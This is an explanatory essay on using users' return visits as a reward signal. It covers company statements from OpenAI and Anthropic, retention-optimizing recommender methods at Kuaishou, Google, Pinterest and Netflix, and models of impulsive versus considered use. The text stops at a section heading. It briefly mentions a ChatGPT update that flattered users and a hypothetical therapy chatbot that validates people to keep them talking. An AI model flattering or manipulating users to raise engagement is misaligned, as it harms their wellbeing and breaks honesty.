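# Return behavior as a reward signal for learning what users value

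## What return measures, and the argument for trusting it

Return behavior is the record of whether, and how soon, people come back to a service. Makers of AI assistants and companies that run recommender systems (software that picks which videos, posts or products a person sees) routinely keep such records. The records cost little to collect, and they seem to offer evidence about whether the service does its users any good, which nobody can observe directly. People tend to go back to a good doctor or a good bakery. If they go back to software for the same reason, a company could learn what its users value by watching who returns, and then train its systems to bring more people back.

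OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes a similar argument for trusting return more than time spent. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return the next day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

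Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, is warier. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, warns that media built for engagement or attention can fail people's long-term interests. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. The January 2026 version says we return to such friends because of the "real positive value" they bring, not out of compulsion.

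Both passages are about a person opening the app again. OpenAI infers usefulness from this. Askell and colleagues allow for two causes, only one of them good, and a log of visits looks the same under either. The two positions are compatible, because OpenAI could grant that some return is compulsive and still hold that most of it isn't. The constitution's passage is also about how Claude should behave, and doesn't set a metric.

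Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, holds a stronger version of the company's view. In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a podcast interview, the host asked him to divide 100 points among metrics such as user numbers, paying subscribers, engagement and retention. Turley put them all on long-term retention. If enough people are coming back in three months, he said, "that means you're really solving their problems". He had just said that no single number was enough, and that the true measure of success was whether the product helps people with whatever they came for. He apparently chose retention as a proxy for that help. He also said that revenue follows from retention, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to want people back, whatever their reason for returning.

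### The terms

A *return* is a new visit or conversation that a user starts after an earlier one has ended. *Retention* is the share of users who return within a stated period. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant on a Monday. If 300 open it again on Tuesday, next-day retention is 30%. If 450 open it again within a month, monthly retention is 45%.

The period over which return is measured can change whether a product looks successful. Turley told BG2Pod that ChatGPT used to be "a pretty worky product", with usage that dropped at weekends and in the summer. Measuring next-day return from a Friday would have made a useful office tool look like a failing one. A retention curve tracks the share of an original group that is still active over time. For most products it falls and stays down, but the podcast's host showed third-party data in which ChatGPT's curve turns up again. Lenny's Newsletter,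 introducing an earlier interview with Turley, described the same "smile", in which users leave, then come back months later and use the product more. Turley's explanation is that people need months to work out which parts of their lives they can delegate, so a one-month measure would miss their return.

Turley also watches weekly active users, which stood at 900 million at the time of the podcast, to see whether people are coming back. That number is a rougher guide than retention because it includes new users, so it can rise while a growing share of earlier users stop returning.

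*Engagement* is behavior during a visit, such as clicks, likes, watch time and session length. Businesses often use the word for return as well, which can imply conclusions that haven't been established. For instance, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents more frequent use and a broader range of tasks as use that has "deepened". More frequent use shows that people return more often, but it doesn't establish that their use is deeper in any sense they would care about.

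*Stated satisfaction* is what users say when asked whether an item, answer or visit was good or worth their time. *Wellbeing* is how a person's life is going over weeks or longer, and researchers measure it with scales for life satisfaction, loneliness or depression. The two can differ, since a person can be pleased with every visit and still be lonelier at the end of the year.

The hardest term to define is *value*, which here means the benefit a user would endorse on reflection, compared with what they would otherwise have done. Askell and colleagues apply a similar test to reliance on Claude, which they consider acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it.

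Behavior alone can't settle what a person would endorse. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, discuss methods that infer people's goals from their actions. These methods commonly assume that people choose optimally, apart from random slips. If a smoker keeps trying and failing to quit, such a method may infer that the smoker truly prefers to smoke. The comparison in the definition matters because an hour with a chatbot is worth less if it displaces an hour with a friend than if it displaces an hour of lying awake.

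Not everyone would accept reflection as the standard. Lyngs and colleagues stage the quarrel as a fictional meeting at a technology company whose executives need a metric to optimize:

- The libertarian wants to keep engagement and correct for addiction by asking people, now and then, whether they are doing what they most want to be doing.
- The user researcher would instead minimize the regret people feel when they look back over what they did.
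- The ethicist distrusts regret, since a person who had lived differently might have regretted that even more, and would draw on older users' experience or on expert accounts of a good life.

The libertarian finds it disrespectful to override what someone wants now for the sake of an inferred ideal self. Defining value as what people endorse on reflection is closest to the researcher's proposal and has the same main difficulty, that people's answers depend on when and how someone asks them. But it lets users decide what they value, which is probably the best reason to prefer it to an expert's list.

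A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure in place of one they cannot. Return is a proxy for value whenever a company interprets it as OpenAI does. A *reward signal* is the number that training pushes a learning system to increase. A proxy need not be a reward signal, because a company can track a number for years without training anything on it.

### How a number comes to shape a system

A recommender begins with a pool of candidate items. For each one it predicts how a particular user will respond, multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results. In a simple case:

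score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × (expected minutes watched)

The user sees the highest-scoring items first. If w₃ is large, long videos that people finish will rank highest. Every term in this example is a form of engagement, so a company that cares about return has to account for it separately, for instance by adding a term for it or by adjusting the weights until more people come back.

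An AI assistant starts as a language model trained to predict text. Its developers then gather judgments about its answers, often by having people or another model compare two replies to the same request, and train it to give replies like the preferred ones. Anthropic, for example, has Claude use its constitution to rank possible responses, and these rankings can help train later versions.

Judgments of this sort usually concern a reply or conversation that has just ended. OpenAI had trouble with this in 2025, when an update made ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what helped. The company withdrew the update, changed how it used feedback, and said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness and "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Return looks attractive by comparison because it comes days or months later, after the user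 has had a chance to find out whether the advice was any good.

Companies usually check a change to either kind of system with an *A/B test*, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares outcomes. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so if one group's retention is higher by more than chance would explain, the version is the likely cause. A company that runs many such tests and always keeps the version with higher retention is optimizing for return, even if it never uses retention to train a model.

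### Four users

Return, engagement, stated satisfaction and wellbeing can point in different directions for the same person. The four users below are imaginary.

| User | Return | Engagement | Stated satisfaction | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student who revises with an assistant, passes the exam and leaves | Stops | Moderate | High | Better |
| Someone who scrolls through videos every night and regrets it | Daily | High | Low | Worse |
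| Someone who plans the week's meals with an assistant each Sunday | Weekly | Low | High | Slightly better |
| A lonely person who chats with an assistant every day | Daily | High | High | Unclear |

Next-day retention gives high scores to the scroller and the lonely user, and usually counts the meal planner as lost. A monthly window includes the planner but gives all three the same score, even though the scroller wishes they had gone to bed. No window helps with the student, who solved a problem and got back to life, as OpenAI says it hopes users will. A satisfaction survey would identify the scroller, but it would miss whatever may be going wrong for the lonely user, whose wellbeing is unclear because it depends on what the daily chats replace.

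Some real users resemble the lonely user. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a popular model, with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users grieved. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, Heath read Turley some of their posts, including one from a person who had lost a friend overnight and wrote, "It was my only friend." Turley answered that the goal had never been to keep people in the product, and that this kind of attachment felt like a side effect, which OpenAI was taking seriously and studying. On a retention chart, a user like this looks the same as one whose problems ChatGPT keeps solving.

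Usage and satisfaction also diverged that week. When Heath asked whether the backlash had hurt usage, Turley said that growth looked positive, though it was only days after the launch. Even so, the company was restoring GPT-4o for paying users. Turley said he listened to heavy users directly because "the data might not actually show their sentiment adequately".

### The argument in four premises

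OpenAI's statement and Turley's remarks both leave out the steps between "people come back" and "the product is good for them". The argument seems to need four premises.

1. *Coming back is a more considered choice than continuing.* During a visit the next video often starts by itself, and what people do within a session can diverge from what they prefer. Someone who has closed the app has had time to do other things and must now pick it over all of them. If that pause makes the choice more deliberate, return should carry more information about value than watch time does.

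2. *Causes of return other than value are weak, short-lived or separable.* People also come back out of habit or craving, because a notification arrived, or because their files and past conversations are there. The argument can admit all of this. It needs such causes to account for few returns, or to fade before the window closes, or to leave traces that let an analyst set them aside, as when a visit begins with a tap on a notification. Turley's preference for three months fits the idea of fading: curiosity may bring someone back tomorrow, but it is less likely to do so a season later.

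3. *What raises return also raises satisfaction and wellbeing.* This is a claim about changes to a product, and a comparison between frequent and infrequent users can't establish it. Frequent users might be happier simply because people with full lives find more uses for an assistant, in which case drawing others back would do nothing for them. What the argument needs is that the changes which bring people back also leave them more satisfied and better off. Turley's example of a good change is giving everyone free access to GPT-4-level technology that had sat behind a paywall, which he says raised both retention and revenue. It is easy to believe that this helped people too, though neither number measures that.

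4. *The link survives when training pushes a system to raise return.* Any link that analysts find in past data reflects the ways in which return happened to rise in the past. Training tries out whatever else the system could do, which might include flattery or stories that break off at the exciting moment, and reinforces what works. The premise is that serving people well remains the main way to bring them back even under that pressure.

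The more heavily a company relies on return, the more of these premises it needs. To read retention on a dashboard as a sign of good health, it must accept the premises about considered choice and rival causes. To pick between two versions of a product by their retention, it must also assume that changes that raise return are good for people. Only a company that optimizes hard for return needs the link between return and what users value to hold up under training. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI spoke of paying attention to return, the mildest of these uses. By 2026 Turley was crediting search and personalization with having "materially moved the way that people come back to the product", which suggests that the company already uses retention to help judge what it builds.

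The premises can also fail separately. If users give no more thought to coming back than to continuing to watch, return has little advantage over watch time, even as a metric to monitor. If the only failure is that return stops tracking what users value once a system is trained to increase it, retention could still be worth monitoring but bad to maximize.

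## How recommenders are trained to bring users back

Google, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou have published accounts of training recommenders to increase return visits, or behavior that tends to come before them. The engineers mostly assume that satisfied people come back. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) say explicitly that people use a system more often when its recommendations satisfy them, so the time between two visits can reflect their satisfaction. Most later work is instead about how to get a system to learn from return visits at all.

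### Why return is hard to learn from

A click comes within seconds of a recommendation, and it is obvious which item the person clicked. Return is a much less convenient signal, partly because lasting changes in how often people visit are rare. In a Google study, *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) followed 2 million infrequent visitors to a very large, unnamed platform. After five months, only about 2.3% had become frequent visitors. When the researchers extended the period to ten months, the median time to become a frequent visitor was 14 weeks.

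Next-day return is far more common, but it still gives the system only one signal per session, hours or days after the recommendations. By then the system in training may be quite different from the one that chose the videos, which makes learning unstable.

Whether users return also depends on things other than the recommendations, such as the day of the week or events in the news. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *AURO* that a user of a popular short-video app had about a 70% chance of returning the next day in one week and about an 81% chance the following week. Most of the gains that engineers report from better training are below 0.1%. An A/B test can still detect gains this small because it compares both groups over the same weeks, but a learning system has to separate them from much larger changes in the return rate.

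Finally, it is hard to tell which recommendation brought a user back. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a session with one relevant item and one irrelevant one. The user may well return because of the relevant item, but a system that learned only from the return would credit both.

### Rewarding a shorter gap

The method of Zou and colleagues gives the system a number after each recommendation:

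reward = w₁ × clicks + w₂ × further browsing + w₃ × (β ÷ time between visits)

The constant β sets the scale, and a shorter gap between visits gives a larger reward because the gap is in the denominator. For each item the system could show, a neural network estimates the immediate reward plus the rewards likely to follow, with later rewards counting for less. The system shows the item with the highest total. The researchers trained a second network to simulate users, because learning by trial and error on real customers would have annoyed them. They tested the method on synthetic data and on logs from online shopping.

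This is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system takes actions, observes rewards and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. The usual mathematical framework is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include whatever matters about the past.

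Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe Kuaishou's version, RLUR, in these terms:

- The state contains the user's profile and recent behavior, the context of the request and the candidate videos.
- The action is a set of eight weights, each between 0 and 4.
- The transition is whatever the user does next: watch, ask for more videos, or leave.
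- The reward is the time until the user opens the app again. It arrives with the last request of a session, and every earlier request gets zero.

RLUR therefore sets the weights in the ranking formula from the previous section rather than picking videos directly, and it can change them with every request. Eight other models predict the kinds of engagement that the weights apply to, and the app shows the six highest-scoring videos. RLUR can raise return only by favoring some kinds of engagement over others.

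The system tries to minimize the total

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the first session, T₂ the gap after the second, and so on. In the live system γ was 0.95, so each later gap counts slightly less than the one before it.

To deal with uncertainty, Cai and colleagues compare each gap with the one they would have expected:

normalized gap = actual gap ÷ predicted gap, up to a maximum of 3

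predicted gap = P(gap is at least T₀) × T₀

T₀ is a cutoff that 60% of gaps fall below. The prediction is deliberately low because this product is a lower bound on the average gap. A user who usually stays away for two days but returns after one now gets a better score than a user who usually returns within an hour but takes a day.

Very active users cause a bias because they return quickly whatever the app shows them and could dominate training. Kuaishou trained one policy for them and another for less active users. Because users return only after a delay, it added immediate rewards based on watch time in seconds and the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, plus a bonus for situations the system had rarely seen. It also gave less weight to training data that fitted the current system poorly.

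Cai and colleagues justify the immediate rewards by noting that engagement and return are positively correlated. But these rewards train RLUR to raise watch time as well as return, so nobody can credit its results to the return reward alone.

In a live A/B test, the researchers compared RLUR with an older method of searching for good weights. After about 100 days, RLUR's users opened the app 0.450% more often, next-day retention was up 0.053%, and seven-day retention was up 0.063%. If these are relative gains, and 750,000 out of a million users would have come back the next day anyway, RLUR brings back about 400 more. That matters to a company of Kuaishou's size, and the researchers consider even a 0.01% change in retention statistically significant.

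In the same paper, RLUR beat the same rival by about 5% on next-day retention in a simulator built from public Kuaishou data, roughly a hundred times the live gain. The simulated and live populations differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to put little weight on simulator results for return. Such results also make up much of the evidence for the methods that came after RLUR.

By 2025, RLUR was the baseline for newer systems to beat. AURO, which several Kuaishou researchers helped to develop, uses a similar reward at the end of each session:

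reward = λ × time until return

Here λ must be negative, so that longer gaps are penalized more. AURO's main addition is a network that groups situations by how well the current policy is expected to perform in them. When users' behavior shifts, this expected performance shifts too, and the policy receives the change as an extra input. AURO also experiments by generating several slightly different sets of weights and using the one with the best average estimate, which lowers the risk of driving users away with bad recommendations.

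Xue and colleagues tested AURO for two weeks on an app with about 25 million daily users. The seven-day average return rate was 0.138 per thousand (±0.089) higher under AURO than under RLUR. A third method gained 0.123 per thousand in the same test, so AURO's special features may have added little to return. However, AURO was the only new method that also raised time spent in the app.

Their offline test reveals more about the theory behind this work. It used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings with no useful record of when people came back, so the researchers assumed that people return more after films they rate highly. They gave a five-star film a retention reward of 3 and a one-star film a reward of −1. That may be a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but it can't show that satisfied people return, because the researchers built that assumption into the data.

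### Three sessions and their rewards

Suppose a person returns to a video app 4 hours after their first session, 20 hours after the second and 70 hours after the third. The table shows the result each formula gives for these return times, leaving out clicks and watch time.

| Gap | Reciprocal (1 ÷ hours) | RLUR's normalized gap (lower is better) | AURO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.250 | 0.2 | −0.002 |
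| 20 hours | 0.050 | 1.0 | −0.008 |
| 70 hours | 0.014 | 3.0 | −0.029 |

For RLUR, the example assumes a cutoff of 40 hours and an even chance of return before then, which gives a predicted gap of 20 hours. The third session would score 3.5 without the cap. For AURO, the example assumes that λ is −0.01 per day, a value that fits the simulator results.

The formulas differ in which improvements they reward most. Cutting the gap between visits from 70 hours to 20 raises the reciprocal by only 0.036, while cutting it from 20 hours to 4 raises it by 0.2, even though the first cut saves 50 hours and the second saves 16. A system trained on the reciprocal therefore gains more reward from making daily visitors return within hours than from bringing back people who have been away for days. AURO's reward counts every hour equally, and RLUR's does so up to the cap.

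Now suppose each session contained two lists of videos. RLUR assigns the 4-hour gap to the second list and zero to the first. It then estimates the total gap that tends to follow each choice of weights. Because it applies no discount within a session, the full 4 hours counts toward the estimates for both lists instead of being split between them. Over millions of sessions, choices that often come before short gaps end up with shorter, and therefore better, estimates.

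GFN4Retention, a method by Liu and colleagues, spreads the reward differently. It trains a recommender to produce each possible session with a probability proportional to that session's reward. Suppose the person opened the app in the same state all three times. The first two sessions both started with list A, followed by list C in one (the 4-hour gap) and list D in the other (the 20-hour gap). In the third session, the app showed list B and then list E.

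The method treats reward as a quantity that flows along these paths. Lists C, D and E receive 0.250, 0.050 and 0.014. C receives more than D because it led to a quicker return. List A receives 0.300, the sum of C and D, because both of those sessions began with it, while B receives 0.014. The trained system would open with A about 95% of the time (0.300 out of 0.314) and follow A with C about 83% of the time (0.250 out of 0.300).

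The general rule is that

flow(now) × P(next | now) = flow(next) × P(now | next)

and the flow at the end of a session must equal its reward. The last probability matters when different paths lead to the same state. In the example each state has only one path to it, so that probability is 1. The credit goes to a whole list, which means that the return still can't distinguish a good video from a bad one beside it. For that, the method relies on immediate feedback:

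combined reward = (1 ÷ gap) × e^(α × sum of immediate rewards)

The parameter α sets how much immediate feedback counts. If α is 1, an extra 2.9 points of immediate reward in the 70-hour session would cancel the advantage of the 4-hour session. In the simulator, removing the immediate rewards cut the click rate by 45% and made the average gap 4.7% longer, so immediate rewards seem to help the system learn about return.

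In live tests, though, the immediate reward was watch time, and watch time rose much more than retention. Liu and colleagues tried the method at two stages of a video platform's ranking process. At the first stage, next-day retention rose by 0.015% and watch time by 0.558%. At the second, watch time rose by 0.224%, while the 0.002% gain in retention was too small to distinguish from chance. Next-day retention rose more among less active users, by 0.069% and 0.056%, but these gains were still smaller than the overall gains in watch time.

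### Rewarding what comes before return

The alternative is to find earlier behavior that predicts return and reward that instead. Researchers call such behavior a *surrogate*. Wang and colleagues at Google tried to predict from infrequent visitors' first four weeks who would be visiting often five months later. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, their model ranked the first higher about 69% of the time. Two of the best predictors were the variety of topics a person watched or read about and how soon they came back to the homepage.

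Each became a multiplier on the reward the system already used. The first is

reward = original reward × e^(5 × change in topic variety)

Variety here is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each topic's share of what the person consumed over two weeks. If someone has watched nine videos on one topic, a tenth on a new topic raises their entropy from 0 to about 0.33, which multiplies the reward for that video by about five. The second is

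reward = original reward × 11 if the person soon revisits the homepage, × 1 otherwise

A revisit counts only if the person also finishes enough of an item or spends long enough on it. This surrogate is also a kind of return, measured over a shorter period.

Predicting return visits isn't enough to justify either multiplier, since people who later become regulars might explore more topics because they already like the platform. In the Google team's A/B tests, both multipliers raised measures of how often people visited, and the gain from the homepage reward came mainly from infrequent visitors. The team plots the gains over the course of each experiment but doesn't give a single summary figure or define its measure of long-term visiting.

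Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, uses a broader set of surrogates. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, report that the company has deployed them in its home feed, related Pins, search and notifications. The surrogates work with ordinary prediction models, so Pinterest avoids the difficulty of running reinforcement learning in every part of the product.

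The team started with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two. The researchers looked for behavior that came before this change. Light browsing across many categories seemed promising until they adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen, after which it predicted less return. Saving Pins, and following one Pin to others like it, remained good signs. Pinterest now has three kinds of *downstream reward*, so called because they depend on what happens after a recommendation:

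- Depth: a₁ + γa₂ + γ²a₃ + …, where each a is the value of a later action in the same session, such as a save, download or screenshot. If a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, saving the first and third Pins that follow earns 1.81.
- Shallow visits: −λ × the number of Pins that a person opens and abandons almost at once. In the home feed, the limit is one second for regular users and half a second for others, and a Pin only counts if no useful action follows.
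- New interests: 1 if the person engages with a Pin unlike anything in their established interests, and 0 otherwise.

Pinterest mostly adds these signals as extra predictions in the ranking score. It chooses their weights to hold immediate engagement steady while raising measures related to retention. For new interests in the home feed, it instead doubles the weight of the relevant training examples. Other researchers have added survey answers about whether people intend to return.

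The home feed tests ran for three to four weeks, each on 1.5% of traffic. Rewarding depth raised weekly active users by about 0.1%. The count of weekly active users is a better guide in an A/B test than for a whole company, because the test compares similar groups. When Pinterest applied the same kind of reward to notifications, weekly active users rose by about 0.11%, but that gain is harder to interpret because a notification is a prompt to come back. For related Pins, people's sessions became 0.15% more frequent.

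An early version of Pinterest's shallow-visit penalty used a one-second limit for everyone. Overall results in the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention was falling among less active users. Pinterest then set different limits for less active and more active users, after which the trends were positive for both groups.

Wang and colleagues at Pinterest explain their results by saying that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to quicker return. People whose sessions lasted over five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner, at the median, than people with shorter ones, though the researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. OpenAI, by contrast, holds that less time in ChatGPT often means the product worked. Both could be right, since people may browse Pinterest for ideas and open ChatGPT to get something done. If so, a surrogate that works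 for one product could be misleading for another.

Netflix has a further difficulty because retention at a subscription service means staying a member, which people can do without watching anything. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention the company's "north star" but consider it impractical to optimize alone, because renewals come long after most recommendations and they want a reward that is sensitive to individual recommendations. Netflix describes the same problem in its experiments, where researchers may use proxy metrics when the main objective is "insensitive or delayed".

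Its recommender therefore learns from a proxy:

reward = f(play, complete, thumb)

If a Netflix member plays the series *One Piece*, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up, the recommendation gets a high reward. The member may take weeks to finish and may never rate the series, so Netflix predicts the missing feedback and trains on the prediction in the meantime. Including the rating brings the reward closer to stated satisfaction than watch time alone would, but it is still a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for satisfaction.

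Pan and colleagues say that a model that does better on past data often makes no difference in an A/B test, or makes long-term results worse. This usually happens because the proxy is flawed and the model has only become better at raising it. Netflix then revises the proxy and tests again.

### Missing outcomes

None of these accounts reports a measure of wellbeing, and with one possible exception, none reports asking users whether their visits were worthwhile. Zou and colleagues worked only with simulated users and shopping logs. RLUR's live results cover app openings, daily users and retention, and those for the flow network cover retention and watch time. Pan and colleagues describe how Netflix builds its reward but give no experimental figures.

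AURO and Pinterest come slightly closer to measuring what users value, because they count complaints. AURO's users marked fewer videos as disliked, and Pinterest's users hid and reported fewer Pins after it introduced the final shallow-visit penalty. Both are good signs, but complaints about individual items would probably miss the person who scrolls through videos every night and regrets it, since that person may not object to any particular video.

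Wang and colleagues at Google may have run the only live test in the group in which return and stated satisfaction rose together. They report that rewarding variety raised users' "overall enjoyment" and that rewarding homepage visits raised the number of "satisfied consumptions", but they don't explain how they measured either one. The results would show stated satisfaction if they came from surveys. If they came from clicks and viewing time, they are two more measures of engagement.

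## Whether coming back is a more considered choice than staying

The argument for trusting return assumes that people think more about opening an app than about continuing to use it. Two mathematical models help to test this assumption. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes that people lose control during a visit but not before it, and works out what a company could then learn from their behavior. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) accepts that people also open apps on impulse, and looks for a way to distinguish those visits from visits that reflect value.

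### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues start with a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want the host to refill the bowl, or may be hoping the host will put it somewhere else, and the host can't tell which by watching the guest eat.

The researchers model such a person as two selves: an impulsive one ("system 1") that reaches for another chip whenever the last one appealed to it, and a forward-looking one ("system 2") that knows how many chips it wants. The names come from psychology's distinction between fast and slow thinking. They treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is close to defining value as what people would endorse on reflection.

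On a platform, the person consumes posts or videos one at a time. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- *Value per item* (v) is the average benefit of an item that the forward-looking self still wants.
- *Span* (q) is the chance, after each item, that this self wants another. It wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, so a span of 0.8 means five items.
- *Moreishness* (p) is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the person moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
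- The *outside option* (W) is what the person would gain by spending the time it takes to consume one item on something else.

While the forward-looking self still wants more, the person gains v − W on each item. After that, further items bring no benefit and cost W each, but the person can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p ÷ (1 − p) unwanted items on average. Therefore

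items per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value per visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The model assumes that return is a considered choice, in which the forward-looking self foresees all this and opens the app only if the net value is positive.

Suppose an item is worth 2, the span is 0.8 and the outside option is 1. The table shows what happens as only the content's moreishness increases.

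| Moreishness | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Items per visit | Net value per visit | Does the user come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 5 | 5.7 | 10.7 | −0.67 | No |

A company that watched only session length would think it was doing better and better, until the user quit. In this example that happens at a moreishness of about 0.83, when a visit would last ten items and be worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the starting numbers, if a company can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. They compare the result to going "cold turkey", and say that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

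Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness can sometimes benefit the user. Suppose value per item rises from 2 to 3 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1. The user is then best off at a moreishness of about 0.55, where visits last about six items and have a net value of 6.5. The longest sessions, of more than 14 items, are again worth nothing. Even without moreishness, a long session can be a bad sign, because it may mean the user took longer to get what they came for. For example, a series of instructional videos may cover what one short video could have explained.

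Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction. In economists' models of addictive substances, past consumption changes how much a person gets from using the substance again, or from going without it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, earlier visits have no such effect on later ones.

### How much a visit reveals

The user in the table comes back at a moreishness of 0.5 and at 0.8, even though three-quarters of the net value has gone. Their return shows that a visit is better than the alternative, but not how much better. A company tracking only this user's returns would get no warning before the user left.

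A system that learns from return behavior could learn more from many people with different alternatives. The net value formula implies that someone will visit if the average benefit per item, counting unwanted items, exceeds their outside option. In the example, the wanted items are worth 10 in total. At a moreishness of 0.5, that benefit is spread over six items, so the average is 1.67. The average falls to 1.11 at 0.8 and 0.94 at 0.85.

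Now suppose people's outside options are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. Everyone visits when moreishness is zero, 78% visit when it is 0.5, 41% at 0.8 and 29% at 0.85. As the number of visitors falls, those who still come stay longer. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking for this pattern. They say a company could also track how often its existing users come, since changes in frequency are easier to interpret than a total. This is probably the best support in their paper for measuring return as well as engagement.

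Even so, return can rank two products wrongly. Suppose one feed is plain, with no moreishness, and another is richer, with a span of 0.9 and a moreishness of two-thirds. People want ten items from the richer feed and consume 12, for a total benefit of 20. Someone whose outside option is 1 gains 5 from visiting the plain feed and 8 from visiting the richer one. But with outside options spread as before, everyone visits the plain feed and only 78% visit the richer one. Averaged over everyone, including those who stay away, the richer feed is worth more (5.4 against 3.75). A company that chose between them by return would pick the worse one, because the decision to visit depends on the average benefit per item, while the gain from visiting also depends on how many items people wanted.

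Return can also rise because someone's life has got worse. At a moreishness of 0.85, the user with an outside option of 1 stays away. If their outside option falls to 0.8, perhaps because a friend has moved away, they start visiting again, and each visit is now worth about 1.5 to them. They are better off with the app than without it, but the app hasn't improved. An A/B test avoids this problem, but comparing retention from year to year doesn't.

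Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys as another check. A company could ask people how worthwhile a session was and see whether the answers improve or worsen as sessions get longer. With the numbers in the table, longer sessions would be more worthwhile on average when moreishness is below 0.8 and less worthwhile when it is above 0.8. The user doesn't quit until moreishness reaches 0.83, so between 0.8 and 0.83 a survey would reveal a problem that the user's return would not.

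### Whether people decide to open an app

These results depend on the forward-looking self deciding before every visit and forecasting correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues don't require users to know the four quantities, but they do assume that people can accurately estimate how much they will get from using the platform. Suppose someone believes that the moreishness is 0.5 when it is really 0.85. They expect a net gain of 4 but lose 0.67, and they keep coming back until they learn better, so their returns are misleading even though they thought about each visit.

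Sometimes people visit a platform without deciding to. The researchers give the example of media embedded in other platforms, where someone comes across a shared video without looking for it. They treat this as a visit that the forward-looking self had no chance to refuse. They also leave out habit formation, which they say may play a major role in overconsumption.

Kleinberg and colleagues propose interrupting people during a session to suggest a break. If many of them leave right afterwards, the content is probably moreish. An app called one sec similarly interrupts people when they open other apps. People install it to reduce mindless phone use and choose which apps it affects. When they try to open one of these, one sec shows a message asking them to think about it, makes them wait briefly and lets them cancel.

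Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, collected data from 280 users over six weeks. According to a summary by the app's maker, one sec, users closed the target app after 36% of attempts to open it. Over the six weeks, the number of attempts fell by 37%.

If people had already made a considered decision before each visit, a short pause should have changed very little. Some may have given up only to avoid waiting a few seconds, but then they can't have valued the visit much. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes a similar result for MindPhone, an app that asks people what they intend to do when they unlock their phones. The app reduced habitual use over 14 days, especially among people whose phone use was more problematic at the start.

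These figures probably overstate how often people in general open apps on impulse, because the users of one sec were trying to cut down and picked the apps that gave them trouble. Nearly two-thirds of their attempts went ahead despite the pause. The results also can't be used to compare coming back with staying, because they include no equivalent pause in the middle of a session. Opening an app could often be impulsive and still be more considered than watching the next video. But the results do show that, at least for these users, opening an app isn't always a forward-looking decision.

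Even a careful decision can mislead a system about what a user values. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) also assumes that people decide rationally whether to engage with something and impulsively how long to continue. They face an algorithm that tries to maximize engagement and adjusts to what they do. Suppose it can offer tempting content, which holds people for ten minutes, or more rewarding content, which holds them for four. If a user always accepts both, the algorithm does best by offering the tempting kind every time. To change that, the user must accept the tempting kind less than 40% of the time (four minutes divided by ten).

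Each time users refuse tempting content, they lose whatever benefit it would have given them. Shirali proves that this sacrifice is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Shortsighted users accept what the algorithm offers, so it keeps offering the same thing. Users need much less foresight if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show that they aren't interested.

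One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even when this delays their progress. Someone might think carefully before each conversation and rightly conclude that it will be better than nothing. A record of those decisions wouldn't show that they would have preferred a chatbot that challenged them more.

### Separating two reasons for coming back

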